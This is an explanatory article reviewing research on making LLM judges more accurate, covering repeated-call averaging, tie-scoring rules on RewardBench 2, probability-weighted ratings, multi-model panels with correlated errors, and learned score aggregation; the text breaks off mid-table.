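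A developer can sometimes get the benefit of averaging from a single call. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, read the probability that the model gave to each possible score and calculated the mean from those probabilities. Suppose a judge would score each of two answers either 7 or 8, with a 0.9 probability of an 8 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the means are 7.9 and 7.6.

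Wang and colleagues tested four judge models on two benchmarks and found that the mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers without writing an explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Ties received half credit, so a strict tie rule can't explain these gains.

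When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the gain shrank to 2.3 points. By the end of an explanation, the score is nearly settled, and the probabilities no longer reflect the other explanations the judge might have written. Repeated calls capture that variation and also work with providers that don't reveal the probabilities.

### Where does "+13.5 points" come from?

Lail and Markham report in their abstract that criteria and averaging together reach 85.8%, a gain of 13.5 points over the baseline. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the 85.8% with eight calls and a criterion, but the baseline of 72.3% comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one call and no criterion. The 13.5-point gain therefore combines a change of method with a change of model.

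| Judge | One call, standard prompt | Eight calls, with criterion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 83.6% | 11.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 83.4% | 11.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 81.5% | 16.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | 85.8% | Unknown |

If a developer started with Sonnet, the new method would add 11.1 points and the switch to Haiku would add another 2.4, for a total of 13.5. Haiku's own gain could be smaller or larger than that, and calculating it requires Haiku's score for a single call, which is missing. A larger gain would not be surprising, since GPT-5.4 mini gained 16.7 points.

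Most of these combined gains come from averaging. If we average first and then add the criterion, averaging accounts for 9.8 of GPT-5.4's 11.9 points and 10.4 of Sonnet's 11.1. Haiku already scored 84.8% with eight calls and no criterion.

With eight calls and the standard prompt, Haiku, the smaller Claude model, beats the larger Sonnet. Its lead comes from precise instruction following, where it scores 64% to Sonnet's 53%, and from safety, where it scores 94% to Sonnet's 88%. The two are within about two points of each other on factuality, focus and mathematics.

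### Do other judges and benchmarks show the same gain?

Sonnet gained 10.4 points, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Repeated calls usually helped in other researchers' experiments too, but by much less.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tested small judges trained to compare two answers against a rubric, and took a majority vote over repeated calls. Over eight test sets, five votes raised the average accuracy of a judge with 8 billion parameters from 65.0% to 68.1%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter version from 64.5% to 67.0%. Nine votes added little more than five. Much of the larger judge's gain came from precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, where its score rose from 31.9% to 45.0%. GPT-5.4 also gained more than ten points from averaging in this domain.

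Writing out an evaluation may be one source of useful variation between votes. In the same experiments, the 8-billion-parameter judge that did this gained an average of 4.8 points from five votes on four of the test sets. A judge trained from the same base model to state only its verdict gained 2.0. However, the first judge had started about two points lower, so most of its extra gain went to closing that gap.

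*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) tested judges on four other sets of benchmarks and broke ties at random. An ordinary judge built on Gemma 2 27B gained 0.6 points from eight calls. DeepSeek-GRM, a judge of the same size trained to write its own principles and then rate each answer, gained 2.7 points from eight calls and 3.1 from 32. Using a second model to filter out the poorer evaluations before adding up the scores raised the gain from eight calls to 4.1 points. *J1* (2025) also reports higher accuracy and fewer ties when its trained judges averaged several ratings.

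Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report the least encouraging results in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They took majority votes from a single judge on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. That example alone proves little, because the judge was wrong more often than right, and a majority of five independent votes, each with 46.3% accuracy, would have been correct only about 43% of the time.

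The correlation between a judge's errors on repeated calls was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a second call on an item it got wrong has a 20% chance of also being wrong. With a correlation of 0.7 that chance is 76%, and with 0.95 it is 96%.

When votes are this correlated, taking the majority corrects few errors. A majority of three independent votes would raise this judge's accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. With a correlation of 0.7, the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use for correlated votes gives an accuracy of only 80.5%. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence typically differed from the observed accuracy by 7.8 points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation differed by 0.8.

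Three differences in method probably explain why Lail and Markham found larger gains. They averaged ratings, which preserves slight preferences that a majority vote would lose. They used a temperature of 1, compared with 0.7 for Yang and colleagues and 0.5 for the DeepSeek experiments, so their calls varied more. They also gave no credit for ties, so averaging could raise accuracy by breaking them, which isn't possible when the judge must name a winner. A gain of ten points therefore seems realistic for a judge that rates answers under similar conditions, and two or three points for one that votes between two answers.

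### When are extra calls worth making?

How much averaging repeated calls helps depends partly on whether a developer needs a reliable average or a reliable verdict on each item. An average over hundreds of items already smooths out much of the noise. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, found that 6% to 9% of verdicts changed when the same judge was given the same input again at a temperature of 0.7, but overall accuracy stayed about the same.

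Rankings of closely matched models are less reliable. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses, repeated its model-judged measurements ten times with GPT-4o mini. The resulting uncertainty was small enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

For single verdicts, Yagubyan calculated how many calls it takes to reproduce the majority verdict of 50 calls. One call matched that majority 86.6% of the time. It took about three calls to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the less stable half of the pairs, even 90% took 15 calls. A developer could therefore make a few calls on every item and make more only where those disagree.

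This procedure would miss items on which a biased judge is consistently wrong, because the judge's first few calls on those items agree. *CyclicJudge* (2026) similarly notes that adding more test scenarios or answers doesn't cancel a judge's systematic leniency or strictness in benchmark averages, so reducing that bias requires using other judges.

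## How much of the measured gain comes from breaking ties?

Lail and Markham count every tie as wrong, so breaking ties, even at random, tends to raise accuracy. Lail reports that GPT-5.4 tied on 353 of 1,729 items with one call per answer and on 77 with eight. The combined gain from criteria and averaging is 11.9 percentage points when ties count as wrong, but it could be as small as 3.3 under RewardBench 2's official rule, which gives partial credit for ties.

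### What happens to the tied items

The table divides GPT-5.4's results into items it got right, items on which it tied, and items on which it gave a wrong answer the highest score outright.

| Method | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, standard prompt | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| One call, with criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Eight calls, standard prompt | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
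| Eight calls, with criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

With one call, the criterion raises the share of right answers by 3.0 points and lowers the share of ties by the same amount. The share of outright wrong choices stays at 7.9%. Some individual items may have moved in other directions, but on balance the criterion turned ties into right answers.

Averaging removes about 16 points of ties. Of these, 9.8 points become right answers and 6.1 become wrong ones, so GPT-5.4 picks a wrong answer outright on roughly 107 more items than before. When it names a single winner, it is right 90% of the time with one call and 85% of the time with eight. Ties tend to occur on hard items, and averaging makes the judge choose on items it previously scored as ties, so this drop doesn't mean that averaging makes the judge worse.

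Ties were most common in precise instruction following, so GPT-5.4's very low score there is partly a result of the scoring rule.

### How large is the gain with partial credit?

Lail describes the single-call baseline as matching the standard protocol for RewardBench 2, but Malik and colleagues apply the partial-credit rule to prompted judges that give ratings. Ai2's description of the dataset could suggest otherwise, because it defines success as scoring the right answer above all three wrong ones.

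Suppose a tie earns an average credit of *c*. The judge's accuracy is then

right + *c* × tied.

Criteria and averaging together raise the first term by 11.9 points and lower the share of ties by 17.2 points, so the combined gain is 11.9 − 17.2*c*. The maximum value of *c* is 0.5, which requires every tie to be between the right answer and one wrong answer. If the right answer is never one of the tied answers, *c* is zero and the official rule gives the same result as the strict one.

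| Average credit for a tie | Gain from criterion, one call | Gain from averaging eight calls | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 points | 9.8 points | 11.9 points |
| 0.25 | 2.3 points | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 0.33 | 2.0 points | 4.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 3.3 points |

If every tie gets half credit, GPT-5.4 scores 81.9% with one call and 85.2% with both techniques. This calculation uses only the accuracies and tie rates from two papers (Lail; Lail and Markham), and neither paper includes it.

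The true gain under the official rule is between 3.3 and 11.9 points if a tie earns the same average credit in both conditions. If the credit differs, the range widens to between 1.7 and 13.5 points. That upper limit matches the headline figure in Lail and Markham's abstract only by coincidence. An average credit of about a third is plausible, because some ties must involve three or four answers and some must leave out the right one. In that case, about half of the published gain would come from the scoring rule.

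The calculation also assumes that a tie means two or more answers share the top score. Lail writes at one point that a tie requires all of the mean scores to be equal. If that meant all four answers, GPT-5.4 would have given them all the same score on a fifth of the items, so Lail probably means only the answers that tied.

The choice of rule affects the gain from averaging much more than the gain from the criterion. Averaging gains more than three times as much as the criterion under the strict rule, but the two gains are almost equal with half credit. Averaging also makes each item five times as expensive to judge, while the criterion adds almost no cost. If we treat the results as unrelated samples, the margin of error is about two points, so neither half-credit gain is clearly distinguishable from chance. The combined gain of 3.3 points would still be larger than its margin.

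A 1.8-point gain from averaging would also be in line with the small gains in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, which broke ties at random.

Breaking ties at random could raise accuracy under the strict rule as much as averaging does, without adding any information about the answers. A developer could add a random number to each of GPT-5.4's single ratings, small enough to break every tie without changing the order of any two different scores. If every tie were between two answers, one of them right, strict accuracy would rise from 71.7% to about 81.9%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 achieved with eight calls.

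Anyone can settle this question with the raw scores Lail has published, by counting how many answers share the top score on each item and checking whether the right one is among them. The papers' tables report accuracy under the strict rule, without this breakdown.

### Does a tie count as a failure in practice?

The official rule is the better guide when a system must choose one answer, because it measures how often the system would succeed if it broke ties at random. If a chatbot has to show the user one of four answers, and the judge gives an 8 to the right answer and one other, picking between those two at random will show the right answer half the time. Lail and Markham have a reasonable defence of their own rule, which is that the judge hasn't helped the chatbot choose between the two.

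The strict rule makes more sense when a developer discards ties, as might happen when collecting preference data. With one call, GPT-5.4 would name a winner on 80% of the items, and 90% of those winners would be right. With eight calls, it would name a winner on 96% of the items, but only 85% would be right. Eight calls score almost ten points higher under the strict rule because it counts only correct labels. A developer who cares more about avoiding wrong labels might prefer one call.

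A developer can also use ties as a sign that the judgment is uncertain. The judge picks the wrong winner, with no tie as a warning, on 7.9% of the items with one call and 14.0% with eight. The eight-call means still give some warning, because they show how close the answers were. The mean of eight whole numbers moves in steps of 0.125, so a developer could treat any lead below a quarter of a point as a tie.

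The strict rule does prevent one serious mistake. In Lail's data, the right answer is always the first of the four. Many standard programming functions return the first of several equal maximum values, so careless code would count every tie that included the right answer as a success. If every tie included it, GPT-5.4 would appear to score 92.1% with one call and 86.8% with both techniques, and averaging would seem to make the judge less accurate.

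### Can direct comparison avoid ties?

A judge that must pick the best of four answers can't produce a tie, and it needs one call per item, whereas rating each answer once takes four. Malik and colleagues published only the score from each judge's better format, so readers can't tell from those scores how much direct comparison helps.

In Jia and colleagues' experiment with the Open Rubric System, the judge did 4.6 points better on RewardBench 2 when it compared answers in pairs than when it scored them separately. Comparing in pairs also changed how the judge used its rubric, so breaking ties may explain only part of the gain.

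Running a comparison in both orders guards against position effects, but there is again no clear winner if the two verdicts disagree. Lail used only ratings, so we don't know whether having GPT-5.4 rate each of the four answers eight times, for 32 ratings per item, would beat a single direct comparison of all four.

### Does a finer scale help?

A scale with more points gives a judge more ways to separate two answers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) compared scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. They had 12 judges rate the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts from the Tulu preference mix. They reported accuracy both with ties counted as wrong and with ties counted as right.

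With only two answers, every tie includes the right one, so a fair score is the average of those two figures. The table shows four of the judges and the mean of all 12.

| Judge | Ties wrong, 1 to 5 | Ties wrong, 1 to 10 | Half credit, 1 to 5 | Half credit, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 61.2% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.1% | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 42.7% | 60.5% | 62.6% |
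| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 34.3% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Mean of 12 judges | 33.8% | 43.2% | 60.4% | 61.0% |

Under the strict rule, the finer scale raises average accuracy by 9.4 points, about as much as GPT-5.4 gained from eight calls. With half credit for ties, the gain is only 0.6 points. InternLM2.5 gains 17 points under the strict rule, but with half credit it is no better than chance on either scale. These judges are smaller and older than GPT-5.4, but their results show that a large gain under the strict rule can come almost entirely from breaking ties.

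A longer scale may not help much if the judge uses only a small part of it. Girrbach and colleagues found that ratings clustered near the top, and that Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10. A judge that picked at random from only three scores, each equally likely, would tie on a third of all pairs.

### Using the probabilities behind the score

The most promising alternative is to average all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. This nearly eliminates ties, because two answers that would both receive an 8 will almost never have exactly the same mean. The mean is also more repeatable than a sampled rating because it requires no random draw.

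Girrbach and colleagues compared this method with ordinary ratings on ten benchmarks, including 1,825 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2. They broke ties in the ordinary ratings at random, so the strict rule cannot explain any gain. They also tried asking whether an answer was good and using the probability of "yes" as its score. The results on the RewardBench 2 pairs, for which guessing would score 50%, were:

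| Judge | Rating from 1 to 10 | Mean from probabilities | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 73% | 85% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 85% | 82% |
| Selene-1 70B | 76% | 86% | 85% |
| Qwen3 14B | 73% | 58% | 88% |

Three of the four judges gained at least ten points from the weighted mean. Their probabilities evidently contained useful information about which answer was better, even when their whole-number ratings tied. Averaging repeated calls estimates a similar mean, which is some reason to think GPT-5.4's true gain is above the bottom of the range calculated earlier. But the comparison isn't exact, because the weighted method required the judge to reply with only a number, whereas GPT-5.4 explained its reasoning first.

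The gains were smaller across all ten benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, from 76% to 80% for Llama and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1, a model trained for judging. The probability of "yes" was less dependable, and on average it was slightly less accurate than ordinary ratings for Llama and Selene-1.

The weighted mean also helped these three judges rank longer lists. Girrbach and colleagues collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the judges' rankings with GPT-5 Mini's. Llama's rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.45, and Selene-1's from 0.40 to 0.48. This shows closer agreement with a stronger model, but not necessarily with people.

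The method lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 pairs by 15 points. Its rank correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so it had a slight tendency to rank worse answers above better ones. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Prometheus, another model trained for judging, scored zero because it didn't follow the instruction to output only a number.

A developer with access to the model's internal activations can instead train a small classifier on them. Qwen3 14B scored 78% to 79% this way on the same RewardBench 2 pairs, depending on the training data. That is higher than its score from ordinary ratings, but about ten points below its score from the probability of "yes", which needs no training.

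## Does a panel of different models beat one good judge?

A panel combines the votes or scores of different models that judge the same item. Repeated calls to one judge can't correct its consistent mistakes. Adding different models may help, but models share many of their mistakes. When Kohli had nine models vote on RewardBench items, the majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 95.5% of the time. Panels tend to beat their average member, so they are useful when nobody knows which member is best.

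### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority votes. If voters choose between two answers, each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as more voters join, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a panel of three that decides by majority is right 78% of the time, a panel of five 84% and a panel of nine 90%. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, a panel of nine is right 27% of the time.

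In 2024, most evaluations with model-based judges used one large model such as GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) instead combined several smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, their panel outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost, and it showed less bias towards answers from its own members' families. Beating the panel's own best member is a harder test, and whether a panel can do so depends on how independent its members' errors are.

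### How many votes is a panel worth?

The correlation between two judges' errors, written φ, is 1 if they fail on exactly the same items and 0 if their failures are unrelated. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of the items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9%. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 on the MNLI sentence pairs. At that correlation, both would be wrong on about 17% of the items, so when one judge was wrong, the other would also be wrong 57% of the time.

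To see what this does to a panel, count each judge's verdict on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If these values have variance σ² and every pair of judges has correlation φ, the mean over *k* judges has variance

σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*.

The mean over *n* independent judges would have variance σ²/*n*. The two are equal when

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

This *n* is the panel's number of effective votes. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, it is 9/4.128, or 2.18. The same formula describes the limit on the value of overlapping requirements in a rubric.

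Adding judges soon helps very little. Five judges with this correlation provide 1.95 effective votes, about 90% of what nine provide, and no number of judges could provide more than 1/φ, or 2.56. Halving the correlation to about 0.2 would give nine judges 3.5 effective votes. However, the formula describes how much the average error varies, not the accuracy of a majority vote, which Kohli measured separately.

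### Nine judges on four datasets

Kohli's judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, and ranged from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judged 1,000 items from each of MNLI, SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. SNLI uses the same task as MNLI, with sentence pairs from another source. In AlphaNLI, the judge reads about two events and picks which of two explanations better accounts for what happened in between. Both datasets have labels from 100 people per item, as MNLI does.

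| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, and only by two items in 1,000.

The last row comes from a simulation. For the language-inference datasets, Kohli measured how often each judge made each kind of error, separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. The simulated judges made errors at those rates, but independently of one another. Grouping the items accounts for all judges doing worse on hard questions, but this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. Difficulty may explain more than that, because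 human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard.

When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time. The 9.1% figure probably overstates the risk on clear-cut questions, because some of the reference labels are debatable. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 human annotators had chosen the reference label. But the judges weren't independent on clear questions either. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 effective votes.

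Choosing judges from different developers helped little. On MNLI, the errors of two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each developer, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Removing Gemini from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

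Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels, or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli's explanation is that models which reason alike make the same errors more often.

A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three recent language models on nine sets of human-labelled items. Jev is a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a similar classifier from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

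Some of this agreement may come from the way the human raters used the scales. On six of the seven sets with graded ratings, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than the raters did. The raters may have followed a convention that the instructions didn't mention, in which case none of the judges would have applied it.

### Do weighted votes help?

To give better judges more influence, Kohli weighted each vote by the judge's accuracy on other items from the same dataset. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.2 points on MNLI and didn't change it on the other three datasets.

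Weighting the judges by accuracy could hardly have changed the panel's results. Their accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so even with proportional weights, the five weakest judges together outweigh the four strongest. The weights can therefore only break ties, of which there were 11. Nine judges can't tie on a two-choice dataset, and on those datasets the weighted panel scored exactly the same as the plain majority.

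Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting votes to account for correlations between judges gave 94.1% accuracy on RewardBench, the best result for any panel there, but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the weight on RewardBench would have scored 95.5%, so better weights existed, but they are hard to find without a lot of labelled data. Kohli's conclusion that no way of combining the votes can overcome their correlation is therefore too strong.

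### Who is the best judge?

Comparing a panel with its best member favors the single judge, because Kohli could identify that judge only by checking every model's answers against the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the nine models on SNLI and RewardBench but third on MNLI, where the much smaller Qwen3-32B came first. A developer who had picked Claude for MNLI would have scored 68.3%, below the panel's 72.0%.

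Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found even larger changes in rank when they ran the three language-inference tests with 32 mostly newer judges from ten developers. Grok 4.6 was the least accurate judge on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 66.0% | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Best judge | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
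| Majority of all 32 judges | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
| Majority of the five most accurate | 73.3% | 86.9% | 93.8% |

The full panel beat the average judge on all three datasets, by 2.4 to 5.3 points, but it beat the best judge only on SNLI. A panel of the five most accurate judges beat the best judge on all three, so Kohli's result may partly reflect weaker members outvoting stronger ones. But its lead was only 0.3 to 1.6 points, which could be chance with 1,000 items. A developer would also need labels to identify those five judges, just as they would to identify the best one.

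The 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The formula implies an average correlation between 0.43 and 0.49 for a panel of that size. Kohli's nine judges had averages between 0.33 and 0.39 on the same three tasks, so the newer models' errors seem to be more alike. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier research which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Li and colleagues also measured how well a panel reproduces human disagreement. If 60 of 100 people choose one label and 40 another, the judges' votes should ideally split the same way. The 32 judges' votes matched the human split about as closely as labels from 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, so labels from four people would match it better than votes from all 32 models.

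### Replacing strong judges with different ones

The most accurate judges don't necessarily make the most accurate panel. Suppose three judges are each right 85% of the time, but two of them always give the same verdict. Those two decide every vote, so the panel is also right 85% of the time. Replacing one of the pair with a judge that is right only 75% of the time raises the panel's accuracy to 91%, provided all three judges make independent errors.

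Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in their data. They scored every possible panel of five and of seven judges on the three datasets and on 1,000 online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. In all eight combinations of panel size and dataset, some other panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the panel made up of the best individual judges. Their diversity measure is higher when the judges differ from the human answers in less similar ways.

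Li and colleagues made panels both more diverse and more accurate by swapping one or two judges. When they chose the most diverse panel that was still more accurate than the original, diversity rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and last. On SNLI, for example, they started with the top seven judges and replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro (the most accurate of all 32) and Qwen3.8-Max with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and 32nd. Accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0%. When they chose swaps purely for accuracy, it rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

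These gains are probably too high, because Li and colleagues chose the panels and scored them on the same items. With thousands of possible swaps, some will look good by luck. In a further check with six different models in the pool and about 1,500 items per language-inference dataset, the diversity-based swaps raised accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.26 points. The gains in diversity itself held up much better, at 24% to 48%. A developer has reason to avoid near-duplicates in a panel, but shouldn't count on a search like this to improve accuracy much before testing the chosen panel on new items.

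### Panels that give scores

Panels may help more when judges score answers on a scale than when they vote. A judge can have biases that other judges don't share, and averaging scores across models reduces their effect.

Sunkavalli's figures for essay marking imply that averaging eight calls to one judge would remove about 31% of the variation that disturbs its ranking of the essays. Averaging one call from each of eight different judges would remove 87.5%, because it reduces the effect of each judge's leanings on particular essays as well as the noise. The calculation leaves out mistakes that all the judges share, which are what limit the voting panels.

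*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of 27 models with human examiners on German law exams. Pooled marks from several models matched the examiners' marks more closely than any single model's did, by as much as 0.15 on a kappa scale. *GPBam*'s own benchmark of 81 public-law cases uses three judges and takes the median of their marks for each case.

The median protects against one faulty judge. If four judges score an answer 7, 7, 8 and 7, and a fifth gives it a 1 because it wrongly refuses to discuss the subject, the mean is 6 but the median is still 7. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove that a single corrupted judge can bias a plain average without limit, and they propose a more robust way to combine scores. On a scale of 1 to 10, though, one judge out of five can move the mean by at most 1.8 points, which is still enough to change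 most rankings. Neither the median nor the *RoPoLL* method helps when most of the panel makes the same mistake.

### Learning how to combine judges

A developer with enough labelled examples can train a small model to combine the judges' scores. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* with ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or conciseness. They split 2,000 examples between training and testing and measured how much of the variation in preference scores each method predicted.

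| Method | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35.3% |
| Mean of ten judges | 49.8% |
| Mean of ten judges, rescaled to fit the labels | 54.4% |
| Small neural network | 57.8% |

The mean of the ten judges' scores did much better than the best single judge, perhaps because the judges assessed different qualities. But the comparison favored the panel, because a judge that scores only truthfulness would be a poor guide to overall quality even if it judged truthfulness perfectly.

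More than half of the network's gain over the plain mean came from rescaling, which corrects scores that are generally too high or too low but doesn't change which answer ranks first. Learned aggregation therefore helped less with choosing between answers than the overall gain suggests. It helped more when judges were unreliable. When Sprejer and colleagues distorted some judges' scores to make them too harsh or too generous, the plain mean lost up to 40% of its predictive power, while the learned versions stayed fairly stable.

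The labels came from a language model, not people. The model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and scored each answer as one of them. The results show that a trained combination can predict these simulated preferences, which may be more regular than real people's.

The learned weights also depend on the preferences in the training examples. In a version of the system that shows each judge's contribution, the harmlessness judge was among the least important. If a developer trained a combination on everyday preferences and then used it to screen for harmful answers, it could give very little weight to the harmlessness judge, the most relevant one for that task.

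### The panel behind Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues used a panel of language models to label training data for their Skywork reward models and also tested the panel as a single judge. They called each model several times when their budget allowed, reduced its answers to one verdict, and then combined the verdicts across models. The panel averaged 86.0% over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o alone and 88.6% for their experimental reward model. It scored 83.2% on RewardBench 2 and 87.8% on JudgeBench.

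These are strong results, but much of the lead over GPT-4o must come from the panel's stronger members. The panel included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 with web search. On JudgeBench, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 86.2% on its own, only 1.6 points below the panel. Liu and colleagues did not list the members' separate scores, so we can't tell whether the panel beat its best member.

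Panel verdicts did little to clean up training data without human help. In an early experiment, filtering preference pairs with a panel of models raised the resulting reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested combinations of reward models. They used two older Skywork models to decide which existing labels to keep, and people agreed with 69% of one model's choices and 72% of the other's. Combining the two gave 71%. For a second pair, agreement was 78% and 84% separately and 86% combined. One model in that pair was trained only on labels that people had verified, and the other mostly on labels from language models, which may be why combining them helped.

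### When is a panel worth using?

A panel is most useful when a developer has few labels and no strong reason to trust one judge over the others, because finding the best judge can take many labels. Suppose one judge is 2.8 points more accurate than a panel, as on RewardBench, and exactly one of the two is right on 6% of items. The developer would need about 290 labelled items before a lead of that size exceeded the 95% margin of error. With 50 labels, the judge would be ahead by only one or two items on average, and the panel would often score higher by chance.

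A single judge is the better choice, and costs less, when there are several hundred labels and one judge is clearly better than the others. The case for a panel is also weak when all the candidates are strong. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested panels of models as judges of debate speeches and found that combining three weak models added about 5 points, while combining a group of strong models added nothing.

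Panels can also make comparisons between models fairer. If a judge scores its own answers 0.9 points too high, averaging its scores with those of two neutral judges cuts that advantage to 0.3. The advantage shrinks less if the other judges share that bias.

Some developers care more about avoiding one kind of mistake than about overall accuracy. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees that accept a piece of database code only if every judge approves it. Suppose each of two judges wrongly approves 10% of faulty programs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If their errors were independent, both would approve only 1% of the faulty programs. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, both would approve 4.5%, still less than half as many as a single judge. But together they would reject about 15% of the good programs, up from 10%.

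## What do reasoning, scored examples and escalation to a larger model add?

A developer can also let a judge reason before it answers, show it an answer that already has a score, or pass difficult items to a larger model. Reasoning helps most. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), it raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by five points on a sample of RewardBench 2 and by nine on JudgeBench. In Lail and Markham's tests, scored examples added one or two points with one call to the judge, but no measurable gain with eight. Their method of escalating to a larger model was worse value than averaging more calls to the small one.

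### How reasoning could replace repeated calls

A reasoning model writes out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens, before it replies. It can go back and check for a possible missing step in an answer before scoring it. One call may also cover several points that would otherwise turn up in separate calls, which should make its scores less random. Lail and Markham suggest that reasoning could replace averaging at a higher price per call, but they did not test this.

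Reasoning might also correct some consistent mistakes, such as misjudging a proof because the judge never works through the algebra.

### Accuracy with and without reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The models chose between two answers from RewardBench, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average over the benchmark's four categories, including its results when reasoning was off and it was helped in other ways.

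| Method | Accuracy | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Combining repeated calls | 80.0% | 3.0× |
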